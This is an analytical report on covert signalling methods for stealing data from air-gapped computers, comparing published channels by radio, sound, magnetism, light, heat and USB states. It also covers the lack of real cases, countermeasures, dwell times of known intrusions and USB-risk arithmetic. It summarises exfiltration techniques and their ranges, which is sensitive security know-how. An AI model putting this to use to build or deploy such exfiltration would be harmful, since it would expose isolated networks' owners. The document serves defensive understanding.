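AirHopper, from 2014, used the FM radio built into many phones at the time as a receiver. Malware on the computer displayed patterns that made the video cable emit an FM signal, which the phone picked up using its headphone cable as an antenna. Anyone looking at the screen would have noticed the patterns, but the cable transmitted just as well with the monitor off, so the malware could wait until then.

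Guri and colleagues reported rates of 13 to 60 bytes per second (about 100 to 480 bits per second) at distances of one to seven metres. With a standard shielded cable, the phone received 97.7% of the bytes correctly at seven metres. With an unshielded extension cable, of the kind people use for projectors, it received 99% correctly at 22 metres. These accuracy figures come from tests at about 14 bytes per second (70 milliseconds per byte), so they can't be used to judge accuracy at the fastest setting.

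RAMBO uses the connections between a computer's processor and its memory, so it needs no screen. In the simplest version, the malware keeps the memory busy for a moment to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. Guri tested it on three desktop computers, using a laboratory radio receiver. At 100 bits per second, he found no errors at up to seven metres. At 1,000 bits per second, 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong at three metres, and above 5,000 the error rate was mostly over 5%. The method also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that owners often use to isolate suspicious programs from the real one.

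### Magnetic fields and sound

A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, does little to block slowly changing magnetic fields. *ODINI* (2018) exploited this by varying how hard a computer's processor worked, which changed the current through its power wires and so the magnetic field around them. The signals changed fewer than 50 times a second. The researchers calculated that even a metal box with walls three millimetres thick would weaken such a field by no more than 5 decibels.

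The method's maximum speed was 40 bits per second, and its maximum range was 1 to 1.5 metres. The range is short because this kind of magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth. In one test, the signal at 20 centimetres was 29 times as strong as the noise. At one metre it should be 125 times weaker, or about a quarter as strong as the noise. The true drop may be smaller because the wires are some way inside the computer's case, but a receiver in the next room would pick up almost no signal.

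Sound can carry data further, but usually slowly. PIXHELL makes an LCD screen hum by displaying alternating bands of black and white. White pixels use more power than black ones, so the bands make the current in the screen's power supply rise and fall, which causes some of its parts to vibrate. *PIXHELL Attack* reports tests of three monitors and a television at 5, 10 and 20 bits per second and at distances of up to 2.5 metres. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 43 decibels, close to the television at the lowest speed, to 5 decibels for a Samsung monitor at the greatest distance and highest speed. One monitor gave a worse signal at half a metre than at one metre. An attacker who didn't know which model was in use would therefore have to rely on luck.

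Guri's laboratory developed most of the methods described so far, so independent work is useful. *InkFiltration* (de Gortari Briseno, Singh and Srivastava, 2022) used the noise of inkjet printers to send about half a bit per second over distances of up to four metres, with fewer than 5% of the bits wrong. This result is in the same range as Guri's results for other mechanical noises, though it doesn't directly confirm any of his measurements.

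### Light, heat and power

LED-it-GO (2017) describes malware that sends data by blinking the light that shows when a hard drive is working. The light flickers in normal use, so a user has little reason to be suspicious. The malware could send up to 4,000 bits per second, too fast for anyone to see separate flashes. Reading the signal at that speed takes a fast light sensor with a clear view of the computer, because most cameras are too slow. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second can read at most about 60 simple on-off bits per second. According to Guri, cameras, including ones on drones, can read such lights from tens or even hundreds of metres away, but at much lower rates.

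Heat is the slowest way to send a signal. BitWhisper, from 2015, works between two computers about 40 centimetres apart, one isolated and the other connected to the internet. One computer runs a heavy workload to warm up, and the other detects the change with the temperature sensors that protect it from overheating. A computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down, so the method sends only one to eight bits an hour, according to a comparison in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026).

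The same comparison lists two rates for PowerHammer, a 2019 method that varies the processor's workload and reads the result from the building's wiring. A sensor on the line that feeds the computer could receive 1,000 bits per second. At the main electrical panel, the rate fell to 10 bits per second because other appliances on the same supply add noise. With this method, the spy needs access to the wiring but doesn't have to be near the computer.

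### Ultrasound to a smartwatch

The three newest methods improve different parts of the chain. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) changes the receiver to a smartwatch. Malware on the computer plays tones of 18,500 and 19,500 hertz, too high for most adults to hear, and an infected watch on the user's wrist records them. A watch has a weaker microphone than a phone, but people rarely take it off, and it is usually close to the keyboard while they work.

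Guri tested powered speakers, speakers with a separate amplifier, and a laptop's own speakers at distances of one to nine metres. He concluded that the method works at over six metres and at up to 50 bits per second. The results were good at 5 bits per second but erratic at 50. At the lower speed, the laptop's signal arrived without errors at every distance. At the higher speed, its error rate was 12.5% at six metres, zero at seven, 100% at eight and zero at nine. Guri suggests that echoes may have improved reception at nine metres.

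Small samples may explain more of it. Nearly all the error rates in the tables are multiples of one in 24, which suggests that each test sent only 24 bits. Receiving 24 bits without a mistake is fairly weak evidence of a clean channel, since it would happen about one time in twenty even if 12% of bits were wrong. At 50 bits per second, the tables also list the same error rates for the laptop and for the speakers with a separate amplifier at all nine distances. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so one column may be a copy of the other.

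The user's body can also weaken the signal. Guri estimates that a dense obstacle directly between the speaker and the watch can reduce it by 25 to 30 decibels, to between a three-hundredth and a thousandth of its power. Typing interfered much less, because most of its noise is at lower frequencies.

SmartAttack is most convincing as a way to send a few bits per second to someone at or near the infected computer. It needs a working speaker, which owners of sensitive computers sometimes remove.

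### Faster and farther from a video cable

Radio from video cables has improved far more than any other method. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes how the colours on the screen set the voltage in the cable, which acts as the antenna. The researchers shaped the emissions to resemble LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power sensors. Their best rate was 21,600 bits per second and their greatest distance was 87.5 metres, but anyone looking at the screen could easily tell something was wrong.

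*TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the signal in an ordinary picture. A digital video cable sends each pixel as a string of ones and zeros. Changing the pixel's colour slightly changes the string, which slightly changes how strongly the cable radiates. The malware can change colours by amounts too small to see, or transmit while the screen looks switched off. It doesn't need administrator rights. None of the 50 volunteers who compared the screen before and after noticed a difference.

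The receiver was a laboratory radio with a directional antenna and an amplifier. The headline figures are 8.1 megabits (million bits) per second and 208 metres, but they come from separate tests:

| Distance | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sending files of up to 10 megabytes | About 2 megabits per second, every character correct |
| 10 m, through 30 cm of concrete | Bits received correctly | 99.1%, against almost 100% without the wall |
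| 20 m | Highest rate | 8.1 megabits per second |
| 20 m | Bits received correctly, 15 different cables | 99.2% on average |
| 120 m | Bits received correctly | 91.0% |
| 208 m, outdoors | Longest distance | One complete packet |

The file transfers are the best guide to what the method can do, because every step had to work. TrojPix transferred files at about 2 megabits per second, still more than six times the previous record for radio signals of this kind, which was 300,000 bits per second at three metres. The results also held up across 12 monitors from nine manufacturers, and three other monitors running within half a metre made little difference.

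The results at longer distances are weaker than they look. A receiver that guessed would get half the bits right, so 91% accuracy at 120 metres leaves many errors to correct. If the errors were scattered at random, Shannon's theory implies that at most about 56% of the transmitted bits could carry data, and the rest would have to be redundancy. At 208 metres, Zhang and colleagues recovered one packet and gave no rate, which shows that a signal can reach that far but not that a spy could rely on it. They also tested screen resolutions only up to 1920 × 1080, so the results may not apply to newer high-resolution displays.

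Even so, TrojPix makes more distant receivers plausible. With most earlier methods the receiver had to be in the same room or on the other side of a wall. A signal that works at 120 metres could reach a parked car or a rented flat across the street, so the intruder would need neither an infected phone nor a helper inside the building.

### Switching USB devices on and off

SPECTER is millions of times slower than TrojPix, and its two main versions use no special radio equipment. Malware with administrator rights repeatedly switches a USB device between active and inactive states. If the device is a phone plugged in to charge, an app on the phone can read the bits by checking whether it is charging. If it is a mouse with a light, a person or a camera can watch the light go on and off.

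Choi and colleagues tried this on a Windows laptop and a desktop running Ubuntu Linux. The laptop could signal to an Android phone and an iPhone at 0.25 bits per second, and the desktop could do so at 0.2. For the iPhone, a researcher watched the charging symbol and noted the bits by hand. The mouse's light signaled at one bit per second on the laptop. A webcam and a USB hub also worked there, more slowly, but a keyboard and a wireless headset did not. None of the five devices worked on the desktop.

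In a third version, a radio receiver picked up the switching itself, but only with its antenna touching the USB cable. The researchers showed a six-bit message and a 48-bit message, both without errors, but gave no overall error rate for any version. A user could also notice the switching, because a phone's screen may light up each time and a mouse would repeatedly stop working, so the malware would have to wait until nobody was there.

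SPECTER matters more for the monitoring it avoids than for its speed. An owner can let staff charge phones from isolated computers while blocking or recording every file that passes over USB. The stolen data would not appear in those records because it never travels as USB data.

### Rates and distances compared

The table lists the main methods. Results from before 2025 show what was possible at the time. Receivers and coding have improved since then, so a new attempt might do much better.

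| Method | Status | Signal | Receiver | Highest rate (bits per second) | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | History (2014) | Radio from a video cable | Phone with FM radio | 480 | 22 m |
| BitWhisper | History (2015) | Heat | Computer beside it | 0.002 | 0.4 m |
| Fansmitter | History (2016) | Fan noise | Phone | 0.25 | 8 m |
| LED-it-GO | History (2017) | Hard drive light | Light sensor or camera | 4,000 | Line of sight |
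| ODINI | History (2018) | Magnetic field | Magnetic sensor | 40 | 1.5 m |
| PowerHammer | History (2019) | Changes in power use | Sensor on the wiring | 1,000 | Along the wiring |
| RAMBO | History (2024) | Radio from memory | Laboratory radio | 1,000 | 7 m |
| PIXHELL | History (2024) | Screen noise | Phone or laptop | 20 | 2.5 m |
| SmartAttack | Recent (2025) | Ultrasound | Smartwatch | 50 | 9 m |
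| TrojPix | Recent (2026) | Radio from a video cable | Laboratory radio | 8,100,000 | 208 m |
| SPECTER | Recent (2026) | USB device state | Charging phone, or someone watching | 1 | Line of sight |

Few of these methods reached their highest rate at their greatest distance, so the last two columns should be read separately. RAMBO reached only 100 bits per second at seven metres. Researchers also chose the place, equipment and time for each test, while a spy may have to accept whatever computer and room the target uses.

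### Signals sent inward

A few methods work in the other direction and could carry commands to malware on an isolated computer. In the mid-2010s the cryptographer Adi Shamir and colleagues aimed a blinking blue laser from more than a kilometre away at a room containing an office printer with a built-in scanner. The scanner recorded the flashes as light and dark, and malware on the network read the message. The malware could reply by switching the scanner's lamp on and off, and the researchers showed that a drone outside the window could both send messages and receive the replies.

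Security cameras offer a similar route, since many can detect infrared light and have infrared lamps for filming at night. In *aIR-Jumper* (2017), malware with access to the cameras flashes the lamps to send data out, and an attacker outside flashes an infrared light at a camera to send commands in. Another proposal uses air conditioning, whose controls are often connected to the internet. An attacker who takes over the controls can warm and cool a room in a pattern that malware detects through the computers' temperature sensors.

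Computers can also use sound to both send and receive data. In 2013 Michael Hanspach and a colleague linked computers through their ordinary speakers and microphones, at 20 bits per second over up to 19.7 metres. Each computer could pass a message to the next, so the message could reach computers well beyond the range of the first.

All these methods require malware on the computer that is already monitoring for the signal. Without it, a laser aimed at a scanner only produces a badly exposed scan, and heating the room only makes the computer's fan run faster. Attackers can therefore use an inward signal to send new instructions without another USB drive, but they still need the first drive to deliver the malware. The NSA's radio plug had the same limitation.

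An intruder doesn't always have to install the listening software. Guri describes an attack called DolphinAttack, which used ultrasound to give voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa commands their owners couldn't hear. An isolated computer with voice control switched on would also act on sounds from the room, though an intruder could make it do only what voice control allows.

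## What such signals could carry, and why no public case uses them

What a spy could steal through a covert channel depends on the channel's speed and the size of the secret. The table gives transfer times at three speeds reached in the laboratory: 20 bits per second, the maximum for PIXHELL, which uses noise from a screen; 1,000 bits per second, which Guri reached using radio signals from a computer's memory; and 8.1 million bits per second, the peak for TrojPix, which uses radio signals from a video cable.

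| | 20 bit/s | 1,000 bit/s | 8.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **256-bit encryption key** | 13 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| **1 MB document** | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours | 1 second |
| **1 TB of data** | 12,700 years | 250 years | 11 days |

Each figure is the number of bits divided by the speed, so real transfers would take longer. A third of each PIXHELL packet was overhead, which raises the time to send a key from 13 seconds to 19. Malware that transmitted for only eight hours a night, while the office was empty, would need two weeks to send the document at 20 bits per second. TrojPix moved actual files at about 2 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take 46 days at that speed.

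Carrying a 1 TB drive out of the building once a week moves data at an average of 13 megabits per second, which is faster than TrojPix's peak rate. A signal is better than a drive mainly when the spy needs a small amount of data quickly, or when no drive ever leaves the building.

### Short secrets are the most exposed

Keys and passwords are so short that even the slowest methods can carry them. SPECTER, which switches a USB device on and off, would need about 21 minutes to send a 256-bit key at 0.2 bits per second, and Choi and colleagues had such short secrets in mind. Sending the same key by heat, at eight bits an hour, would take 32 hours. A spy who has been recording encrypted messages elsewhere may be able to read them all with one stolen key.

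Plain text is fairly exposed too. A page of 3,000 characters takes 20 minutes to send at 20 bits per second, so malware that picked the right page could do serious damage.

Until recently, most of these methods were too slow to steal large collections of data. The 235 gigabytes that hackers reportedly took from South Korea's military would take 60 years to send at 1,000 bits per second, but 11 days at TrojPix's file speed. TrojPix reached that speed at ten metres in a laboratory, so a spy would need to keep an antenna close to the computer for those 11 days.

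### Four conditions at once

Outside a laboratory, an attack needs four conditions to hold at once. Malware must be running on a computer that can read the secret. A receiver must be within range and able to pass the data on. The noise must be low enough, and nobody must notice the malware or the receiver. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the attack would work one time in sixteen.

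Nobody has relaxed the first condition, though TrojPix at least manages without administrator rights. Researchers have made more progress with the other three.

Receiving the signal used to be the hardest part, because most radio methods needed special equipment close by. *TEMPEST-LoRa* describes how malware can imitate the signals of LoRa sensors well enough that an ordinary LoRa gateway, which collects readings from such sensors, accepts them and could forward them over the internet. A spy might then use a gateway that a stranger had installed nearby, although the researchers ran their distance tests with gateways they had bought themselves. At the setting that reached 87.5 metres, the malware sent about 1,160 bits per second, but messages longer than 40 bits often failed, so it would have to send a key in pieces.

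Noise has also become less of an obstacle. In *When LoRa Meets EMR* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues applied the same radio technique to signals from a computer's memory. LoRa spreads each symbol over a range of frequencies and a longer time, and the receiver combines the pieces so that the signal stands out from the noise. They decoded it up to 250 metres away. Their malware also adjusted its signal when other programs kept the processor busy, a complication that earlier work had ignored. The trade-off was low speed. *TEMPEST-LoRa* lists the method at 1.25 to 14 bits per second, so sending a key would take between 18 seconds and three and a half minutes.

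TrojPix did most to hide the sender. SPECTER, which can also trigger notifications on the computer, did least.

These results came from different methods. The least noticeable method still needed a laboratory radio, and the one that worked with ordinary gateways needed a blank screen or an empty room. None of the experiments took place at a guarded site where staff were working and watching for spies.

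### The missing field cases

As far as ESET could tell, none of the 17 frameworks it compared in 2021 used a physical signal. Its selection criteria don't explain this, because they allowed any kind of hidden channel. ESET mentioned alleged sightings elsewhere, but none had led to a public analysis reviewed by other specialists.

No case made public by early December 2026 appears to have used such signals. GoldenJackal's attacks, which TechRadar reported in 2024, relied on USB drives, and so did the tools in the Ruby Jumper campaign. The Soviet typewriter bugs and the NSA's radio plugs aren't exceptions, because they used added transmitters.

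The best-known alleged case is badBIOS, malware that the security researcher Dragos Ruiu claimed in 2013 to have found on his laptops. He said it let infected machines communicate by ultrasound through their speakers and microphones. Hanspach's experiment that year showed that such a link was possible, but nobody independently confirmed that Ruiu's laptops had one. Specialists who examined files he had shared found nothing unusual in them, and there is no working sample of the malware to test.

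### Why are there no cases?

Spies may find USB drives easier to use than such signals. If malware came in on a drive that regularly goes back out, the same drive can take the stolen files with it, and the spy doesn't have to hide a receiver. This explanation doesn't depend on there being undiscovered campaigns. It also fits the three frameworks that ESET knew only from leaked CIA documents, since those used USB drives too.

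Such attacks may also happen without anyone detecting them. Security companies get no reports from isolated computers, but a USB drive also passes through connected ones, where researchers can find part of the attack. A spy who listens from a parked car leaves nothing on a connected computer for them to find.

Suppose 30% of all operations against isolated networks had used signals. If researchers were as likely to discover those as the ones with USB drives, the chance of finding none among the 17 frameworks would be 0.7^17, or about 0.2%. If researchers were only a fifth as likely to discover a signal operation, the chance would be about 25%. If the true share were 10%, the two chances would be 17% and 69%. The 17 frameworks were not a random sample, but the absence of signals among them makes it unlikely that signals were common, unless they are very hard to detect. Intruders could still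 have used them occasionally.

Governments may also know of cases and keep them secret. When the office of US Representative Shontel Brown called for a new investigation in 2026, it said that much about TEMPEST remains classified. The last review by Congress's auditors was the GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986). It examined whether the armed forces followed the national policy on stray emissions but, according to Brown's office, not how well the government's efforts stopped the threat.

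This secrecy is weak evidence that spies use malware to make computers signal, because TEMPEST also covers passive eavesdropping, which would be reason enough for secrecy. The documents Snowden leaked from the NSA are of limited help, because the press had published so few of them by 2016.

Convenience is the best explanation of the three, since it accounts for the known cases without assuming any unknown ones. Several kinds of evidence could overturn it:

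- **Malware from an isolated computer** that contained code for varying fan speeds, screen patterns or memory use would prove that someone had at least prepared such an attack.
- **A phone app that decoded these signals** would be easier to find, because phones do connect to the internet. If security companies searched large numbers of phones and found none, attacks that use staff phones would look rare, but the search would miss a radio across the street.
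- **Intrusions where no drive could leave** would test the explanation directly. If convenience is the reason, spies should turn to signals once an owner lets data in only through a one-way device. Malware that collected files on such a network, with no visible way to send them, would be a strong hint.
- **Declassified files or new leaks** could reveal whether governments had kept cases quiet.

### How well countermeasures work

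Distance is the simplest defence, and it is enough against most methods. Ten metres from an isolated computer, heat, magnetic fields and most of the sounds in the published tests would be too weak to use. Radio is much harder to stop this way. To keep every receiver 250 metres away, the range that Shen and colleagues reached, an owner would have to control about 20 hectares, which is possible for a military base but not for a bank in a city.

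Extra shielding around a video cable gives only limited protection. The cables that Zhang and colleagues used for TrojPix were already shielded. They wrapped further materials around one and measured the signal at 20 metres. Copper mesh worked best, cutting the share of correct bits from about 99% to 91%, but a spy could still recover the data. Without the mesh, accuracy fell to the same level at 120 metres, so adding it had about the same effect as moving the receiver 100 metres further away. Foil, ferrite and a nickel alloy reduced accuracy less.

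Walls have a similar effect. In the *TEMPEST-LoRa* tests, two interior concrete walls reduced the signal at ten metres to within a few decibels of the weakest signal the receivers could decode. One more wall might have made it too weak to decode, though a better antenna might have made up for the loss.

A properly shielded room is much stronger. According to Shen and colleagues, the TEMPEST standard requires at least 100 decibels of shielding, which weakens a signal ten billion times. Their signal got through 78 decibels of shielding with a cheap portable receiver. They estimate that a better antenna and amplifier would add 22 to 70 decibels, and the low end of that range would just reach the standard. A room that barely meets it may have little margin against the best methods, though many ordinary metal enclosures would fail sooner. Even a good room needs some empty space around it, since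 slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal.

Replacing the copper video cable with optical fibre removes the antenna that TrojPix and *TEMPEST-LoRa* depend on. Zhang and colleagues think this would work better than shielding, but they didn't test it, and it wouldn't stop radio signals from the computer's memory.

Banning phones and watches removes the receivers that staff carry in, including smartwatches like the one Guri used to pick up ultrasound. Nobody has measured how well such bans work in practice. They depend on people remembering to take off their watches, and they have no effect on a receiver outside the building. Removing the speakers stops ultrasound but not fan or screen noise.

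Jamming, which means drowning out the signal with stronger noise, would also disrupt legitimate radio, including Wi-Fi and medical devices, and *TEMPEST-LoRa* notes that malware could switch to another frequency. An owner could instead jam at the source by keeping the computer's memory busy with meaningless work. BleepingComputer reports that all the defences proposed against Guri's memory radio, including restricted zones and metal enclosures, have drawbacks.

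Monitoring could catch some methods and miss others. Shen and colleagues built two detectors for their radio signal, one of them a neural network, but the spy's receiver picked up the signal from much farther away than either detector did. SPECTER should be easier to catch, because sending a random 256-bit key would switch the same device on or off about 128 times, far more than in normal use. Choi and colleagues suggest logging these events, but they haven't tested a detector, and malware with administrator rights could potentially alter the log.

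### Should owners deal with USB drives first?

ESET advises owners to block the techniques known malware has used before they spend money on defending against signals that no public attack has used. The researchers who build covert channels want owners to start defending against those signals earlier. *TEMPEST-LoRa* argues that current standards concentrate on disconnecting the computers themselves and largely ignore commercial wireless devices within about 100 metres. ESET sells software that blocks malware and academics publish papers about new channels, so both sides have an interest in the matter.

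ESET's argument is stronger for most owners of air-gapped computers, because controlling USB drives also helps protect against covert signals. A computer can't send these signals until malware reaches it, and the known attack frameworks delivered their malware on USB drives.

The researchers' case is stronger for defenses that take years to prepare. An owner can ban phones in an afternoon, but adding a shielded room to a finished building is slow and expensive. Anyone designing a new site for signing keys or military plans should decide about shielding before construction starts, even if there are no known attacks, because the building may be in use for decades and the methods are improving quickly. A plant that mainly fears sabotage has much less reason to pay for shielding.

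## How long intrusions lasted and what reliability can be inferred

The known breaches of air gaps give a rough idea of how long intruders stay inside, but hardly any idea of how often they get in.

### Dwell times in the known cases

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The table covers the main cases in which someone reached isolated equipment or used tools built to do so. Dates marked "est." are estimates, and "published" means only the date of the public report is known.

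| Case | Entry | Discovery | Dwell time | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad | October 1976 (est.) | July 1984 | Nearly 8 years | A bug in another country's embassy |
| USBStealer, all targets | 2005 (est.) | 2014 (published) | About 9 years | Outside researchers |
| Stuxnet at Natanz | 2007 (est.) | June 2010 | About 3 years | Spread beyond the target |
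| Agent.btz, US military | Mid-2008 (est.) | October 2008 | Perhaps a few months | Outgoing signals |
| ProjectSauron, all targets | June 2011 (est.) | September 2015 | About 4 years | Odd traffic on a connected network |
| GoldenJackal, embassy in Belarus | August 2019 (est.) | October 2024 (published) | About 2 years, if continuous | Outside researchers |
| GoldenJackal, EU government body | May 2022 (est.) | October 2024 (published) | 22 months, if continuous | Outside researchers |
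| Infected drives, Japan's army | April 2024 | February 2025 | 10 months | A slow computer |
| Ruby Jumper | Unknown | December 2025 | Unknown | Outside researchers |

The entry date for Agent.btz is mostly a guess. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reported that the NSA could not tell how long the worm had been inside. The researcher Mikko Hypponen saw it on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that the worm had circulated elsewhere for months but had reached the Pentagon only recently.

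Most of the dwell times are longer than a year, but the rows for USBStealer and ProjectSauron cover whole campaigns. A campaign against thirty organisations can run for four years even if no single intrusion lasts more than a few months.

### ProjectSauron

ProjectSauron is one of the 17 frameworks that ESET compared. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* describes it as a spying platform that infected more than 30 organisations, including military and government bodies, mainly in Russia, Iran and Rwanda. When someone plugged a USB drive into an infected connected computer, the malware reformatted the drive and reserved several hundred megabytes that Windows could not recognise. This hidden area had one folder for data going in and another for data coming out. The owner had approved the drive, so software that blocks unknown drives did not stop it.

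Kaspersky wrote that ProjectSauron had entered air-gapped networks in "a few cases". This is a plainer claim than most security companies make, but Kaspersky did not identify the networks. It also never found the code that started the malware on an isolated computer, though it suspected a rarely used zero-day exploit.

Kaspersky discovered the campaign in September 2015, when one of its products detected unusual traffic on a client's connected network. The attackers had prepared different files and servers for each victim, so finding one infection was little help in finding the next. Kaspersky was sure it had seen only a tiny part of the campaign.

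### Why there is no failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often air gaps fail without knowing how many isolated networks exist, how many attempts failed and how many intrusions went undetected. Targets rarely disclose failed attempts, such as a guard confiscating a drive or malware failing to start.

Suppose the public knows of 10 successful intrusions. The true total is 20 if researchers discover half of all successes, and 500 if they discover one in 50. The success rate is then between 2% and 50% if there were 1,000 attempts, and between 0.02% and 0.5% if there were 100,000. The same 10 cases are therefore compatible with an air gap that fails half the time and one that fails once in 5,000 attempts.

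More research would narrow the range only slowly, because the lack of reports from isolated computers leaves security companies with what ESET calls "a significant blind spot". Even Stuxnet, the malware specialists have studied most, is not fully known. McDonald and colleagues wrote that there were further versions nobody had recovered.

The discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical. Analysts noticed Agent.btz because it sent signals out and Stuxnet because it spread widely, so the undiscovered cases probably include those of the most careful intruders.

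It is harder to tell whether the table overstates or understates dwell times. The table omits long intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, such as one that began in 2022 and stays hidden until 2030, but also short ones that owners stopped within a day and never mentioned.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Researchers revealed four of the 17 frameworks in the first half of 2020, perhaps because attacks had increased or because more people were looking. According to SecurityWeek, most frameworks' activity seemed to stop soon after researchers exposed them. ESET thought their operators had probably abandoned them, but security software on isolated machines might instead have been too out of date to recognise them.

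### Small risks add up

An owner can still work out how the risk grows with use. Let p be the chance that plugging in a drive infects the network, and N the number of times people plug one in. One insertion is harmless with probability 1 − p, and N independent insertions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one infection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1% and 20 insertions a week, N is 1,040 a year and the chance is about 65%.

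| Chance of infection per insertion | Insertions per week | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 65% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 20 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1% | 5% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times N, so making each insertion ten times safer has almost the same effect as making a tenth as many insertions. The advantage of reducing N is that an owner can count insertions, whereas nobody has measured p at a guarded site. The closest figure is from Mie Prefecture, where fewer than one drive in 200 was infected.

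Staff could reduce N by putting a week's files on one drive instead of twenty. This helps less than the formula implies if the files still come from twenty office computers, since any of those could infect the drive.

The formula also assumes that each insertion is an independent risk, which is rarely true. Suppose staff make all 1,040 insertions with the same ten drives, and each drive has a 0.1% chance of being infected all year and a 99.9% chance of being clean all year. The average risk per insertion is still 0.1%, but the chance of an infection during the year is only about 1%. If the ten drives came from one contaminated batch, as the Japanese army's probably did, they would tend to be infected together or not at all.

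A determined intruder breaks the assumption more dangerously, by deliberately raising p. Suppose p is 1% in the one year in ten when a spy service attacks the office computers that staff use to fill the drives, and zero in other years. In the year of the attack, an infection is practically certain at 20 insertions a week and still 65% likely at two. Reducing insertions therefore works much better against stray malware than against a targeted attack.

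### What each control would have stopped

The main controls on removable media would have affected different cases. The table is a judgement based on how each attack worked, since nobody has rerun the attacks against these controls.

| Control | Would probably have stopped or exposed | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or blocking USB ports | Agent.btz, Japan's infected drives | Equipment altered before delivery |
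| Scanning every drive at a separate station | Agent.btz, Japan's infected drives | Stuxnet before June 2010, ProjectSauron |
| Running only programs on a permitted list | Agent.btz, USBStealer | The first version of Stuxnet |
| Patching by hand | Tools that reuse a flaw after its fix | Zero-days, users who open a disguised file |
| Logging inside the gap | Agent.btz | Malware that stays quiet, if staff log only network traffic |
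| One-way gateway into the network | Theft by USBStealer and ProjectSauron, if no drive leaves | Sabotage by Stuxnet |

Where an owner can't remove or disable every USB port, ESET (2021) suggests leaving working ports only on the machines that need them. Software that accepts only approved drives gives weaker protection, as ProjectSauron showed, though it would have blocked the personal drives at Itami if nobody had registered them.

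A scanner mostly detects malware that somebody has already reported, so it lowers p for stray infections but much less for code written for one victim. The scans at Neda, for example, missed Stuxnet.

Cluley recommends scanning drives on a dedicated isolated computer. That computer is a good target because it accepts everybody's drives. If it ran Linux without the September 2026 fix, a device like the one The Hacker News described could take it over as soon as someone plugged it in. The computer could then report infected drives as clean or infect clean ones.

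A computer with a list of permitted programs refuses to run anything the owner hasn't approved, even if no scanner has seen it before. Such a list might not have stopped the first version of Stuxnet, which ran within Step 7, a program that any list at Natanz would have had to include. Later versions carried stolen but valid signatures, so a list that allowed all signed software would have allowed parts of them. A list that checks a program's exact contents would probably have blocked the altered unlocking programs on TetrisPhantom's secure drives, but one that checks only names would have let them run.

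The signals that exposed Agent.btz also helped to disable it. According to Nakashima, NSA analysts wrote a program that recognised the worm's requests for instructions and replied with an order to shut down. A log of every drive inserted and every new program could also expose malware that sends no such requests, provided somebody reads the log.

Owners also need to keep logs for longer than many do. Every intrusion in the first table with a known dwell time lasted at least ten months, except Agent.btz. An owner who deletes logs after 90 days could discover such an intrusion and have no record of how it began.

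A one-way gateway that only lets data in helps against theft but not sabotage. Plant operators who mainly fear sabotage may prefer one that only lets data out, so that managers can see readings but nothing can enter through it. But updates still have to come in somehow, and neither kind of gateway would have stopped a contractor from connecting an infected laptop at Natanz.

### The price of slow patching

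An old attack can keep working on isolated machines that are updated slowly. According to ESET, USBStealer needed Autorun, which Microsoft switched off in an August 2009 update, but the tool could still infect any machine without that update.

In the decade before ESET compared the 17 frameworks, Microsoft fixed about one critical shortcut flaw a year. If fixes appear at random at that rate, a machine that staff update once a year lacks at least one of them about 37% of the time. With monthly updates, the figure falls to 4%. (Both figures are averages of 1 − e^(−t) between updates, where t is the number of years since the last update.) Shortcut flaws are only one of many kinds, so the true gap in protection is larger.

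Each update also means bringing files across the air gap again. At a 0.1% risk per insertion, twelve update visits a year would add about 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of infection. Updating seems worth that risk for most owners, especially if staff can first check the files against a supplier's signature.

Even an owner who installs every patch on the day of its release will be too late to stop some attacks. Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*).

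### Isolated and connected networks compared

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, nearly all of which presumably involved connected networks, the median dwell time was 14 days, compared with years for the isolated networks in the first table. Much of the difference comes from the kind of intruder rather than from worse detection on isolated networks. Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal themselves, and Mandiant reports that victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases.

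A fairer comparison is the median for espionage, which was 122 days. The older cases also come from a time when intrusions generally lasted longer. The overall median in 2015 was 146 days, according to a news report on the website Fixed Intel. The intrusions at Itami (ten months) and Natanz (about three years) were still long by either standard, though two famous cases can't establish what is typical.

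Poor monitoring may explain more of the delay than isolation does. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, malware that stayed on connected network devices for nearly 400 days because the devices cannot run ordinary security software. An isolated network that nobody monitors has the same weakness. South Korea's military intranet, by contrast, had a hidden live connection, and the intruders took what they wanted in seven weeks.

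The comparison favours isolation much more on who can get in. In Mandiant's cases, 32% of intrusions began with a software exploit, 11% with a deceptive phone call, 10% with access left over from an earlier break-in and 6% with a phishing email. None of these normally gets an intruder onto an isolated network, although each can give a patient intruder a foothold on the connected side. The criminal trade in access also depends on live network connections. The median time between one group's break-in and its handover of access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

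A breach of the US Air Force's main cloud platform, Cloud One, may be a recent example of separation limiting the damage. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that the intruders did not affect classified or mission-critical systems. But Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, traces that claim to one anonymous source, who called the breach a "minor nuisance". Another source said the intruders had reached the controls for the whole platform. Nobody has reported whether they tried to reach anything classified.

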